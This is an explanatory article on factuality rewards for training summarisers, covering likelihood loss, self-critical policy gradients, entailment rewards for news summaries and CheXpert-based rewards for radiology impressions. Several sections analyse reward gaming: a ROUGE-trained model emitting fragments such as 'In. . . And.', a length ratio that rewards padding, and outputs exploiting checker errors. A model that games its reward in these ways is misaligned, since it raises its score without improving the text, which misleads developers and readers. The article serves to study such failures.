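# Factuality rewards for fine-tuning text generators: combining entailment checks and entity overlap with likelihood training

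## How text generators are trained, and what a factuality reward adds

A text generator is a model that takes an input and writes text about it, one word at a time. Examples include programs that summarize news articles, systems that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, and chatbots that answer questions from retrieved web pages. Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect many inputs, each paired with a text that a person wrote for it, and adjust the model until it gives those texts a high probability. The trained model writes well, but its text often contains statements with no basis in the input, such as a wrong name or a disease that the X-ray does not show.

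A factuality reward is one remedy. During training, the model generates an output, an automatic checker scores its factuality, and the training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Such a score can involve a source and a reference. The source is the input, such as an article, an X-ray or retrieved pages. The reference is the human-written text paired with that source in the training data. An output is factually consistent if the source supports everything the output states. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) use essentially this definition in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, and they distinguish consistency from truth. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is still consistent with the article.

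### How often current models make unsupported statements

In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues cited studies in which up to 30% of machine-written summaries contained factual inconsistencies. The closest equivalent for the models of 2026 is in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which tested five large language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models summarised Chinese novels, research papers, news stories, recorded talks and EU laws. Four automatic methods then split each summary into single claims and checked each claim against the source. Averaged over the four methods, support scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the model and the kind of text, so roughly one claim in four or five failed the check.

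Other recent measurements differ greatly from that one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined 98,020 claims from the generated answers that Google places above its search results. They found that the pages cited in the answers did not support 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1%, and for another 7.0% the text that the researchers' software could retrieve did not address the point. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a different checker, HallOumi, to audit the same product's answers to medical questions. Of the 12,175 cited statements that HallOumi could score, 52.9% lacked support. Medical questions may well be harder, but a good deal of this nearly fivefold gap probably comes from differences in the checkers and in how each audit divided the text into statements.

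Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, counts whole summaries instead of claims. For its public leaderboard, models summarise more than 7,700 articles, and the company's own detector flags any summary it scores below 0.5. In the launch results, which cover slightly older models, the detector flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, the lowest rate, and 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

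These figures are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of all claims lacked support and the errors fell independently, a summary of ten claims would be error-free only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), yet Vectara's detector passed the great majority of summaries. Errors cluster, and the articles, instructions and summary lengths differ, which may explain part of the gap, but probably some checkers are also too strict, others too lenient, or both. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara, acknowledges that purpose-built detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify unsupported statements accurately. This is a problem for training as well as auditing, because a factuality reward relies on the same sort of checker.

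### The likelihood loss

Write $x$ for the source, $y^*_t$ for the word at position $t$ of the reference, and $y^*_{<t}$ for all the reference's words before that position. The standard training loss, as Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, set it out, is

$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

At each position $t$, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), or likelihood loss for short, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that the human wrote. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

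Suppose the source is an X-ray of a healthy wrist and the reference text is "No fracture was seen". The model gives the four words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.51, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 1.53. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower this total, then repeats the process with other examples.

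The loss for each word depends only on the word's probability, so "No" gets no extra weight even though it matters most to the meaning. If the probability of "No" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "A" rises by more than 0.3, the loss rises by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the model's most probable report now describes a fracture. If "No" stays at 0.6 and "was" falls from 0.9 to 0.45 because the model favours "is", the loss also rises by 0.69, but only the tense of the report changes. On CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with short summaries, the average summary in the version that Paulus and colleagues used has 53 tokens (words or pieces of words). Averaged over a text of that length, the lost negation adds 0.013 per token. Gross errors do raise the loss more, since a probability of 0.01 for "No" would contribute 4.6.

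Every term in the sum also conditions on the reference's earlier words, so the model continues human-written text in training but has to continue its own text in use. Paulus and colleagues describe how errors then accumulate, a problem known as exposure bias. If the model opens with "A" where "No" belonged, then "fracture was seen" is a natural continuation, and so is "in the distal radius", since reports that mention a fracture usually give its location. Each word is likely given the ones before it, but the sentence describes an injury that does not exist.

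The reference summaries can also contain statements that the source does not support. When Liu and colleagues ran their source-only check on human-written summaries, those scored between 0.69 and 0.85. Some of the shortfall is surely checker error, and some is useful background. The lowest score was for popular-science articles about research papers, in which journalists routinely explain things that the paper leaves out, and the human score recovered once the checkers could also consult the web. For training, though, it makes little difference whether the added fact is true. When a reference states something that $x$ does not contain, the loss falls as the model gives that statement more probability, and the model learns to add similar material when it is given other sources. The study does not show how strong this effect is, because it scored the references without training any model on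 them.

### What a checker compares, and how

A reward can compare the output with the reference or with the source, but only comparison with the source tests factual consistency directly. Suppose an article reports that a firm is hiring 200 people in Leeds and that its shares fell. The reference reads "Firm hires 200 in Leeds after strike", though the article never mentions a strike. The model writes "Firm hires 200 in Leeds as shares fall". A reward based on the reference gives no credit for the falling shares, which the article supports, and would have given credit for the strike, which the article doesn't mention. A reward based on the source would credit the falling shares but not the strike. But it would also give full marks to any sentence copied from the article, however trivial, whereas comparison with the reference gives information about which facts were worth reporting.

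The simplest checkers count names. An entity recogniser is a model that marks the named things in a text and labels them by type: people, places and organisations in news, diseases and organs in medicine. Once it has run on two texts, a program can count the matches. Suppose the output names four entities, the reference names five, and three appear in both. Precision is the share of the output's entities that match, 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference's entities that the output covers, 3/5 = 0.60. The usual summary of the two is their harmonic mean, F1:

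$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

Invented entities lower precision, and omitted entities lower recall. Counting entities is reasonable because Kryściński and colleagues observed that most errors by the summarisers they studied involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns, while wrong negations were less common. But "No fracture was seen" and "A fracture was seen" contain the same single entity, so their F1 is 1 even though they contradict each other.

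An entailment model can in principle catch that case. It is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three outcomes: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. It is often called an NLI model because the task is known as natural language inference. Given the premise "No fracture was seen in the left wrist", the hypothesis "The left wrist shows no visible fracture" follows, "The left wrist shows a fracture" contradicts it, and "The left wrist is swollen" does neither.

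The standard training sets for entailment consist of pairs of short sentences, but a factuality check may have to compare one sentence with a whole article. Kryściński and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on MNLI, one of the standard sets, could do this. On 503 hand-labelled pairs of an article and a summary sentence, it reached 51.5% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, where guessing gives 50%. They then made their own training data from sentences in news articles, paraphrasing some to serve as consistent examples and altering others by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun or by adding or removing a "not". The same type of network reached 74.2% after training on these examples, which still leaves about a quarter of its verdicts wrong. Entailment models have improved since, but any errors they still make carry over into a reward that uses them.

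Papers on factuality rewards also report some general measures of text quality:

- ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the output shares with the reference.
- CIDEr, which comes from image captioning, also compares word sequences but gives more weight to rare ones.
- BERTScore matches words by the similarity of the numerical vectors that the language model BERT computes for them, so a synonym earns credit.
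- Perplexity is the exponential of the average likelihood loss per word; for the wrist report it is $e^{1.53/4} \approx 1.47$, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among one and a half equally likely words.

None of these four scores measures fluency, though authors often treat them as evidence of it. A fluent text reads naturally, which means it is grammatical, avoids repetition and moves sensibly from one sentence to the next. ROUGE, CIDEr and BERTScore measure resemblance to a reference, so a well-written paraphrase can lose points. Perplexity measures predictability, and a sentence that repeats itself can be very predictable. Asking readers is more direct, but it is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues put 787 candidates through a qualifying test, kept 167, and had three of them rate every summary for each of 1,820 sources. Few teams can afford to do that for every training run they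 want to compare, so most use the automatic scores instead.

The raters also scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human references for coherence but below them for faithfulness to the source, so fluency and factual consistency need separate measures. ROUGE cannot replace a factuality check. Kryściński and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it does not correlate with factual correctness.

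### Turning a score into a training step

Gradient training needs a loss with a slope. The likelihood loss has one, because a tiny change to any of the model's parameters slightly changes the probabilities, and therefore the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which to move every parameter.

A checker's score has no usable slope with respect to the model's probabilities, because the score is computed only from the finished text. Suppose "A" has probability 0.60 and "No" has 0.30, and the model always writes the most probable word. If the probability of "A" drops to 0.59, the text stays the same, and so does the score. If it keeps dropping, "No" eventually becomes more probable than "A", the text changes, and the score jumps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The same holds for ROUGE and any other score computed on finished text.

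The way round this is to have the model sample its words at random according to their probabilities, and to ask for the average score over everything it might write. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $r(y)$ for the score of a text $y$, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

Each $r(y)$ is now a fixed number, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, smoothly. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, we can replace $\nabla p_\theta$ with $p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$:

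$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is again an average over the model's own outputs. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, but we can get an unbiased estimate from a single sampled output by multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by its score. This method, called the policy gradient, doesn't require differentiating the checker, so the checker can be any program that returns a number.

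In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If all scores lie between 0.4 and 0.7, every sample gets a push upwards, bad ones included, and only the differences between pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score helps. As long as $b$ does not depend on which text the model sampled, the average gradient stays the same, because the extra term is

$$b \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

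Self-critical training, which Paulus and colleagues adopted from research on image captioning, uses a baseline that needs no extra network. For each source the model writes two texts: a sample $y^s$, and a greedy output $\hat{y}$ that takes the most probable word at every step. The greedy output's score serves as $b$. Written as a loss to minimise, this gives

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

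For example, the sampled report might open with "No fracture was seen" and score 0.6, while the greedy report opens with "A fracture was seen" and scores 0.5. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so minimising the loss raises the log-probability of the sampled report with a weight of 0.1.

Suppose the model gives the first word a probability of 0.30 for "No", 0.60 for "A" and 0.10 for everything else, treated as one word for simplicity. The model computes these probabilities from one raw score per word. The gradient of $\log p(\text{No})$ with respect to the three raw scores is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for "No", −0.60 for "A" and −0.10 for the rest. With a weight of 0.1 and a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, the raw scores change by +0.07, −0.06 and −0.01. After renormalising, "No" rises from 0.30 to about 0.33 and "A" falls from 0.60 to about 0.57. This step is one tenth of the step likelihood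 training would take if the sampled report were the reference. If the sample had scored 0.4, the weight would have been −0.1 and "No" would have fallen to about 0.27. If the two scores being compared were equal, the weight would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as the score $r$. On CNN/Daily Mail, their method raised ROUGE-1, the single-word version, from 38.30 under likelihood training to 41.16. A factuality reward uses a factuality checker in place of ROUGE.

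The factuality reward addresses some of the likelihood loss's weaknesses better than others. A missing "no" can now lower the score substantially, provided the checker detects it. But the same weight of 0.1 applies to every word of the sampled report, including both "seen" and "No", so training needs many samples to isolate the word that changed the score. Exposure bias shrinks because the model now trains on continuations of its own words. Unsupported statements in the references still affect the reward unless the checker compares the report with the source.

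The new loss contains no term for readability, so any text that scores above the greedy output becomes more probable, even if no person would write it. Paulus and colleagues warned that a model can raise a score like ROUGE without making its output more readable or relevant. Developers therefore keep the likelihood loss in a weighted sum, called the mixed loss, or add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of its likelihood-trained predecessor.

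## News summaries rewarded for following from the reference summary

The mixed loss entered news summarisation as a cure for unreadable text. Paulus and colleagues defined it as

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{NLL}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-critical loss and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, mainly to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses, so the likelihood loss had far more influence than a share of 0.0016 suggests.

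They trained three versions of one network on CNN/Daily Mail, using the likelihood loss alone, the reward alone, and the mixed loss. Both reward-trained versions started from the likelihood-trained one. The reward was ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the length of the longest series of words it shares with the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. Crowd workers then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five workers per summary.

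| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and by far the least readable text. One of its summaries, of an article about a Formula One race, starts with two good sentences and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

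A little arithmetic shows why such fragments can pay. Suppose the output has $n$ words, the reference has $k$, and $m$ of them match. Then precision is $m/n$, recall is $m/k$, and ROUGE-1 is $F_1 = 2m/(n+k)$. If the model adds one more word, which has a probability $q$ of matching, the expected score rises when

$$\frac{2(m+q)}{n+k+1} > \frac{2m}{n+k}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{m}{n+k} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

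At an F1 of 0.40, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 20% chance of matching. "In" and "and" often have a higher chance than that, whether or not they are part of a sentence. ROUGE-L also requires the right order, but the incentive is similar. This is reward gaming, because the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

The likelihood loss penalizes the fragments. To write "In." the model has to give more probability to a full stop after "In" and less to the words that normally follow it. References almost never have a full stop there, so the loss rises. Adding this loss to the reward reduced the ROUGE-1 gain by 1.29 points from the 2.86 achieved with the reward alone, and readability was rated slightly higher than with likelihood training.

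The likelihood term probably became standard because it needs no new data or second network, and because the mixed model had the best human ratings of the three. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the mixed loss with every reward they tried, citing readability. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, describes the mixed loss alongside a later method that uses a KL penalty instead.

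A readable summary can still be wrong. The mixed model's summary of the same race article states that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the two collided in Belgium. Nobody rated the summaries for factual consistency, which was normal at the time. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) complained that researchers reported ROUGE, sometimes with human ratings of relevance and fluency, and that neither explicitly examines consistency.

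### The entailment reward

Pasunuru and Bansal kept the mixed loss and changed the reward. Their summariser followed See, Liu and Manning's 2017 design, which can copy words from the article as well as choose them from a vocabulary, and uses an extra loss to discourage returning to the same passage. The checker was a small decomposable attention model for entailment. They trained it on MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, and it reached 74.5% accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs.

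To score an output $y$, the program takes the whole reference $y^*$ as the premise and each of the output's $m$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$ in turn as the hypothesis. It averages the entailment probabilities and multiplies the average by the ratio of the two lengths in tokens:

$$r_{\text{Entail}}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|y^*|} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y^*, s_j).$$

Pasunuru and Bansal included the ratio because very short sentences received misleadingly high entailment scores. They also tried using the full article as the premise, but this worked less well, most likely because the classifier had not been trained on such long premises. Comparing sentences pair by pair also did worse. A generated sentence may condense several reference sentences, and then no single one entails it.

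A second reward, ROUGESal, is meant to encourage the choice of important content as well. It is ROUGE-L with a weight on each word. The weights come from a model that learned to pick out important phrases by training on a question-answering dataset, in which people had marked the answers in Wikipedia text.

Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the two rewards, switching after each mini-batch (the small group of examples behind a single training step), so they didn't have to choose a weight for each reward, as they would have if they had added them together. Alternating still weights the rewards implicitly. When steps are small, two successive updates change the model about as much as one update on the sum of the rewards, so alternating is close to giving both a weight of 1. A reward whose scores vary more between the sampled and the greedy output still has more influence. They also still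 had to tune $\gamma$, and used 0.9985 for ROUGE, 0.9995 for ROUGESal and 0.9999 for the entailment reward. A later method, *DORB* (2020), replaced the fixed rotation with a bandit algorithm, which tries the available rewards and learns during training which to use next.

### What the reward changed

The reward phase used only 5,000 training examples, less than 2% of the data. The table gives the results on CNN/Daily Mail. METEOR, in the last column, also measures resemblance to the reference, but counts word stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches, as well as identical words.

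| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE reward | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal reward | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE and entailment | 40.37 | 17.89 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and entailment | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Used alone, the entailment reward barely changed ROUGE-1 but produced the best METEOR score. Adding it to ROUGESal raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.07. On DUC-2002, an older set of news articles on which it had not trained, the combined model scored 38.95 on ROUGE-1, compared with 35.97 with the ROUGE reward and 35.50 with likelihood training alone.

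To measure entailment, Pasunuru and Bansal reported the average probability that an output sentence follows from the reference. It rose from 27.21% under likelihood training to 28.98% with the entailment reward. The plain ROUGE reward, which involves no entailment model, reached 28.23%, 0.75 points below the entailment reward. The test used the same classifier as training, so some of the gain may come from outputs that exploit the classifier's mistakes.

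The entailment reward raised the share of four-word sequences that do not occur in the article from 8.81% to 10.26%, so more copying doesn't explain the gain. The share was almost the same with the ROUGE reward (10.23%). All of these models were highly extractive, taking most of their wording from the article. Even with the entailment reward, more than 97% of two-word sequences were copied.

Crowd workers compared the combined model's summaries with those of See, Liu and Manning's model on 100 articles. They preferred the combined model for relevance by 55 to 34, with 11 ties, and for readability by 54 to 33, with 13 ties. If the workers had no preference, splits that uneven would each arise only about 3% of the time. But the two models differ in both rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of entailment. The instructions for relevance combined importance, correctness and redundancy,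 so a worker could prefer a summary for its choice of content while overlooking a false statement.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) noted in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that these experiments never tested whether summaries became more correct. Their own data suggest that such a test would have needed a large sample. Crowd workers checked 100 summaries by See, Liu and Manning's model against the articles and found errors in only 8%, compared with 25% and 26% for two newer models that rephrase more. Halving the 8% error rate would change the verdict on about four summaries in a hundred.

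Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, came closer to a direct test. Three experts rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. For factual consistency, Pasunuru and Bansal's model scored 4.82 and See, Liu and Manning's scored 4.65. For fluency, the scores were 4.86 and 4.79. It isn't clear which version of Pasunuru and Bansal's model the experts rated. Fabbri and colleagues describe it as having both rewards, but they label it ROUGESal, and its ROUGE-2 of 17.97 equals the published score of the version without the entailment reward. The entailment reward may therefore not have contributed to the higher consistency score.

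### Whether the reference follows from the article

Pasunuru and Bansal used transitivity to justify taking the reference summary as the premise. If the article entails the reference, and the reference entails a generated sentence, then the article entails that sentence. They assumed that the article entails the reference.

Human raters have since found that many reference summaries are not faithful to their articles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged whether summaries were faithful, with 1 meaning that every judgement was favourable. The CNN/Daily Mail references averaged 0.84, and most of the models tested scored higher. In XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the references averaged only 0.37. The experts in *SummEval* also rated the CNN/Daily Mail references, at 4.47, lower than both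 of the models just compared.

In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022), three automatic checkers ranked CNN/Daily Mail as the most factual of the datasets compared, by a large margin. This seems to suggest the opposite, but it is a ranking of datasets, and it fits with the human ratings, which also put CNN/Daily Mail far above XSum. The paper attributes the result to how closely the references follow the articles' wording.

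How much harm the exceptions do depends on their kind. Fabbri and colleagues found that many of the references contained links and teasers for other stories, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news". A summariser can learn a stock phrase like that because it recurs, and the entailment reward then gives it full credit whenever the reference also contains it. A detail that a journalist added to one story is much harder to predict from the article, so the reward will seldom reinforce it. The damage was probably modest on CNN/Daily Mail but could be much worse on XSum. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into the prompt of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Doing the same with CNN/Daily Mail references lowered it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

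The argument from transitivity also works in only one direction. The article can support a sentence that the reference does not, as with the falling shares in the Leeds example. The summariser copied most of its wording from the article and made few errors, yet its sentences had an average entailment probability below 30%. Many of the low-scoring sentences must therefore have been correct but reported facts missing from the reference. This reward largely measures whether the model chose the same facts as the journalist.

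The classifier is another weak point. Falke and colleagues used the same type of network, trained on SNLI alone, to choose among five candidate summaries of an article. In a sample where every article had at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the summariser's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. The classifier's choice was incorrect 51.4% of the time, about the same as a random pick (50.7%). One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. The classifier gave 96% to the claim that the house "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing", and 86% to a correct sentence. Falke and colleagues used sentences from the article as premises, so the error rates may not be exactly the same with a reference summary as the premise, but a classifier that scores shared words so highly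 would have the same weakness.

### What the length ratio pays for

The ratio $|y|/|y^*|$ lowers the reward for short outputs, as Pasunuru and Bansal intended. With a 60-token reference, a six-token output with an entailment probability of 0.9 scores only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

But the ratio has no upper limit, and this changes what the formula measures. Suppose that every generated sentence has the same length $\ell$. Then $|y| = m\ell$, the $m$ cancels, and

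$$r_{\text{Entail}}(y) = \frac{\ell}{|y^*|}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y^*, s_j).$$

Multiplying the average probability by the length ratio in effect turns the average into a sum, so any extra sentence with a probability above zero raises the reward. Three sentences of 20 tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 score 0.40 against the 60-token reference. A fourth 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.05 lowers the average to 0.3125 but raises the length ratio to 1.33, so the score rises to 0.42. If the fourth sentence contradicted the reference and had a probability of zero, the score would stay at 0.40. Under self-critical training, a sampled summary with the 0.05 sentence would score higher than a greedy one without it, and the model would become more likely to pad its summaries.

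Pasunuru and Bansal did not report output lengths, so it is uncertain whether the summaries became longer. The likelihood loss and the short reward phase both worked against this, but the METEOR result is suspicious. METEOR gives recall more weight than precision, so extra material lowers the score only a little, and in *SummEval* the two systems with the longest outputs had the two highest METEOR scores. Longer summaries would explain why the entailment reward alone raised METEOR by 1.88 points and ROUGE-1 by only 0.12. The model that Fabbri and colleagues tested wrote 66.6 words on average, against 63.5 for See, Liu and Manning's, but this is weak evidence about the length ratio if that version lacked the entailment reward.

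ROUGE would not have exposed the problem either. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) found that on CNN/Daily Mail its F1 version rises steeply with summary length up to about 100 words, although researchers often assume that it penalises long summaries. Even when a program picked sentences from the article at random, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 24.5 to 29.6 as its summaries grew from 43 to 82 words. At about that rate, eight to ten extra words would raise the score by as much as the combined model's entire gain of 1.02 points over likelihood training. People may have a similar bias. In a small rating study by Sun and colleagues, informativeness ratings for summaries made of an article's opening sentences rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7 when the length limit increased from 50 to 110 words.

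Capping the ratio at 1 would be a simple fix. Short outputs would still lose reward, and the fourth sentence in the example would lower the score from 0.40 to 0.31.

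## Radiology summaries rewarded for reporting the right findings

Chest X-ray reports suit a factuality reward better than news articles do. Most of them deal with the same short list of conditions, so a checker can look for each condition by name instead of judging whether one free-form sentence follows from another. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) bases its reward on such a list.

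The source text is the findings section of a radiology report, where the radiologist describes what the X-ray shows. The model summarises the important findings in an impression, and the radiologist's own impression is the reference. In *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) cite studies in which more than half of referring physicians read only the impression. Their network, trained on the likelihood loss alone, became the baseline for the 2019 work. When they checked 100 of its summaries, 24 left out critical information and 8 contained inaccurate or unsupported statements, so a useful reward had to penalise both kinds of error.

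### From a summary to a list of marks

Zhang and colleagues extracted the facts with the CheXpert labeller. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced this rule-based program to label X-rays using the accompanying radiology reports. It covers 14 observations: 12 conditions, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), plus "support devices" and "no finding".

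The labeller first searches the text for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention affirms a condition, denies it or leaves it uncertain. A rule for "cannot exclude" runs before the one that treats "exclude" as a denial, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung) counts as uncertain. Finally, the labeller merges the mentions into one mark per observation, and marks "no finding" as present if no condition is present or uncertain.

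Zhang and colleagues dropped the rare and ambiguous observations, which left nine at Stanford University Hospital and eight at Rhode Island Hospital. They counted uncertain mentions as present. Each summary then becomes a fact vector, a list of $m$ marks that are each 1 (present) or 0 (absent). With $v$ for the reference's vector and $\hat{v}$ for the output's, the reward is the share of marks that agree:

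$$s(\hat{v}, v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i].$$

Suppose the reference is "pneumonia is seen" and the output is "pneumonia is not seen". All three reference words appear in the output in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.86. The correct paraphrase "the lungs show pneumonia" shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 2 × 1/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.29. ROUGE-L therefore gives the contradiction a much higher score than the paraphrase.

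The fact vector reverses that order. On the nine marks used at Stanford, the paraphrase fully agrees with the reference and scores 1. The contradiction differs on pneumonia and on "no finding", so it scores 7/9 ≈ 0.78. This score is high for a contradiction because neither text mentions the other seven conditions, which count as agreement, but self-critical training uses only the difference between two scores.

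The reward penalises misses and false alarms equally. If the findings suggest a 30% chance that the radiologist's impression will include pneumonia, leaving it out is correct 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours mentioning a condition only when that chance is above one half, although a doctor would probably want to hear about a dangerous condition even when the chance is much lower.

The vector also omits details such as size, side and certainty. "Small left effusion" and "large right effusion" produce the same marks, as do "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia", so the factuality reward doesn't fall when the model turns a suspicion into a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly addressed errors that flip a condition between present and absent.

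### Three losses and two hospitals

The training loss extends the mixed loss from news summarisation with a third term:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{R}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{C}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{NLL}}.$$

$L_{\text{R}}$ is the self-critical loss with ROUGE-L as the score, and $L_{\text{C}}$ is the same loss with the correctness score $s$. After tuning on held-out reports, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.97$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.03$ for both hospitals.

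With these weights, one more correct mark out of nine adds as much to the reward as a rise of 0.11 in ROUGE-L. Suppose a sampled impression gets one more mark right than the greedy impression and scores 0.05 higher in ROUGE-L. The reward terms then push up the log-probability of each sampled word with a weight of 0.97 × (0.11 + 0.05) ≈ 0.16. The likelihood term pushes up the log-probability of each reference word with a weight of 0.03, assuming the code sums both losses over words in the same way.

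The training sets had 89,992 reports from Stanford and 84,194 from Rhode Island, and the test reports came from later months at the same hospitals. Every reward-trained version started from the baseline and kept the likelihood term. Zhang and colleagues computed an F1 score for each observation over the whole test set and averaged these into a "factual F1". They did not use plain agreement for evaluation because a model that never mentions a rare disease would agree with the reference about that disease nearly every time.

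| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (baseline) | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Correctness reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The correctness reward alone gave the highest factual F1 at both hospitals, but its ROUGE-L was lower than that of the ROUGE reward alone, by 1.5 points at Stanford and 2.8 at Rhode Island. With both rewards, ROUGE-L was only 0.2 and 1.0 points lower, and the Stanford difference is well within the margin of error. No version scored below the baseline on either measure.

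The gains varied by condition. With both rewards, F1 at Stanford rose from 69.5 to 82.9 for pneumothorax but hardly changed for pneumonia (46.7 to 46.8). The labeller may be partly responsible. In tests by Irvin and colleagues, its F1 for recognising statements that a condition was absent was 0.977 for pneumothorax and 0.750 for pneumonia. But F1 for pneumonia did rise at Rhode Island, from 63.5 to 69.2, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gains shifted between conditions from one training run to the next, so the difference could also be due to chance.

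### Why the ROUGE reward improved correctness

The ROUGE reward, which uses no fact extraction, gained 7.3 points at Stanford, compared with 10.0 for the correctness reward, and 4.0 points at Rhode Island, compared with 6.1. Zhang and colleagues called this their most surprising result.

A likely reason is that likelihood training encourages stock phrases. On Stanford's tuning set, 34% of the baseline's summaries but only 17% of the human ones contained "no significant interval change", meaning that the X-ray looks much like the previous one.

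Suppose that, for a certain patient, radiologists would write just this phrase 10% of the time and report a new effusion the other 90%, in any of 30 wordings with a 3% chance each. The stock phrase is then the single most probable text, so a model that generates the most probable text will write it. Suppose also that two wordings of the effusion have an average ROUGE-L of 0.5 against each other and zero against the stock phrase. The stock phrase then has an expected score of 0.10, while any of the effusion wordings has 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47. Training on ROUGE therefore favours reporting the effusion, which also earns the report one more correct mark from the labeller. Zhang and colleagues counted the phrase only for the model with both rewards, where it fell to 24%, so nobody has tested this explanation on the ROUGE reward alone.

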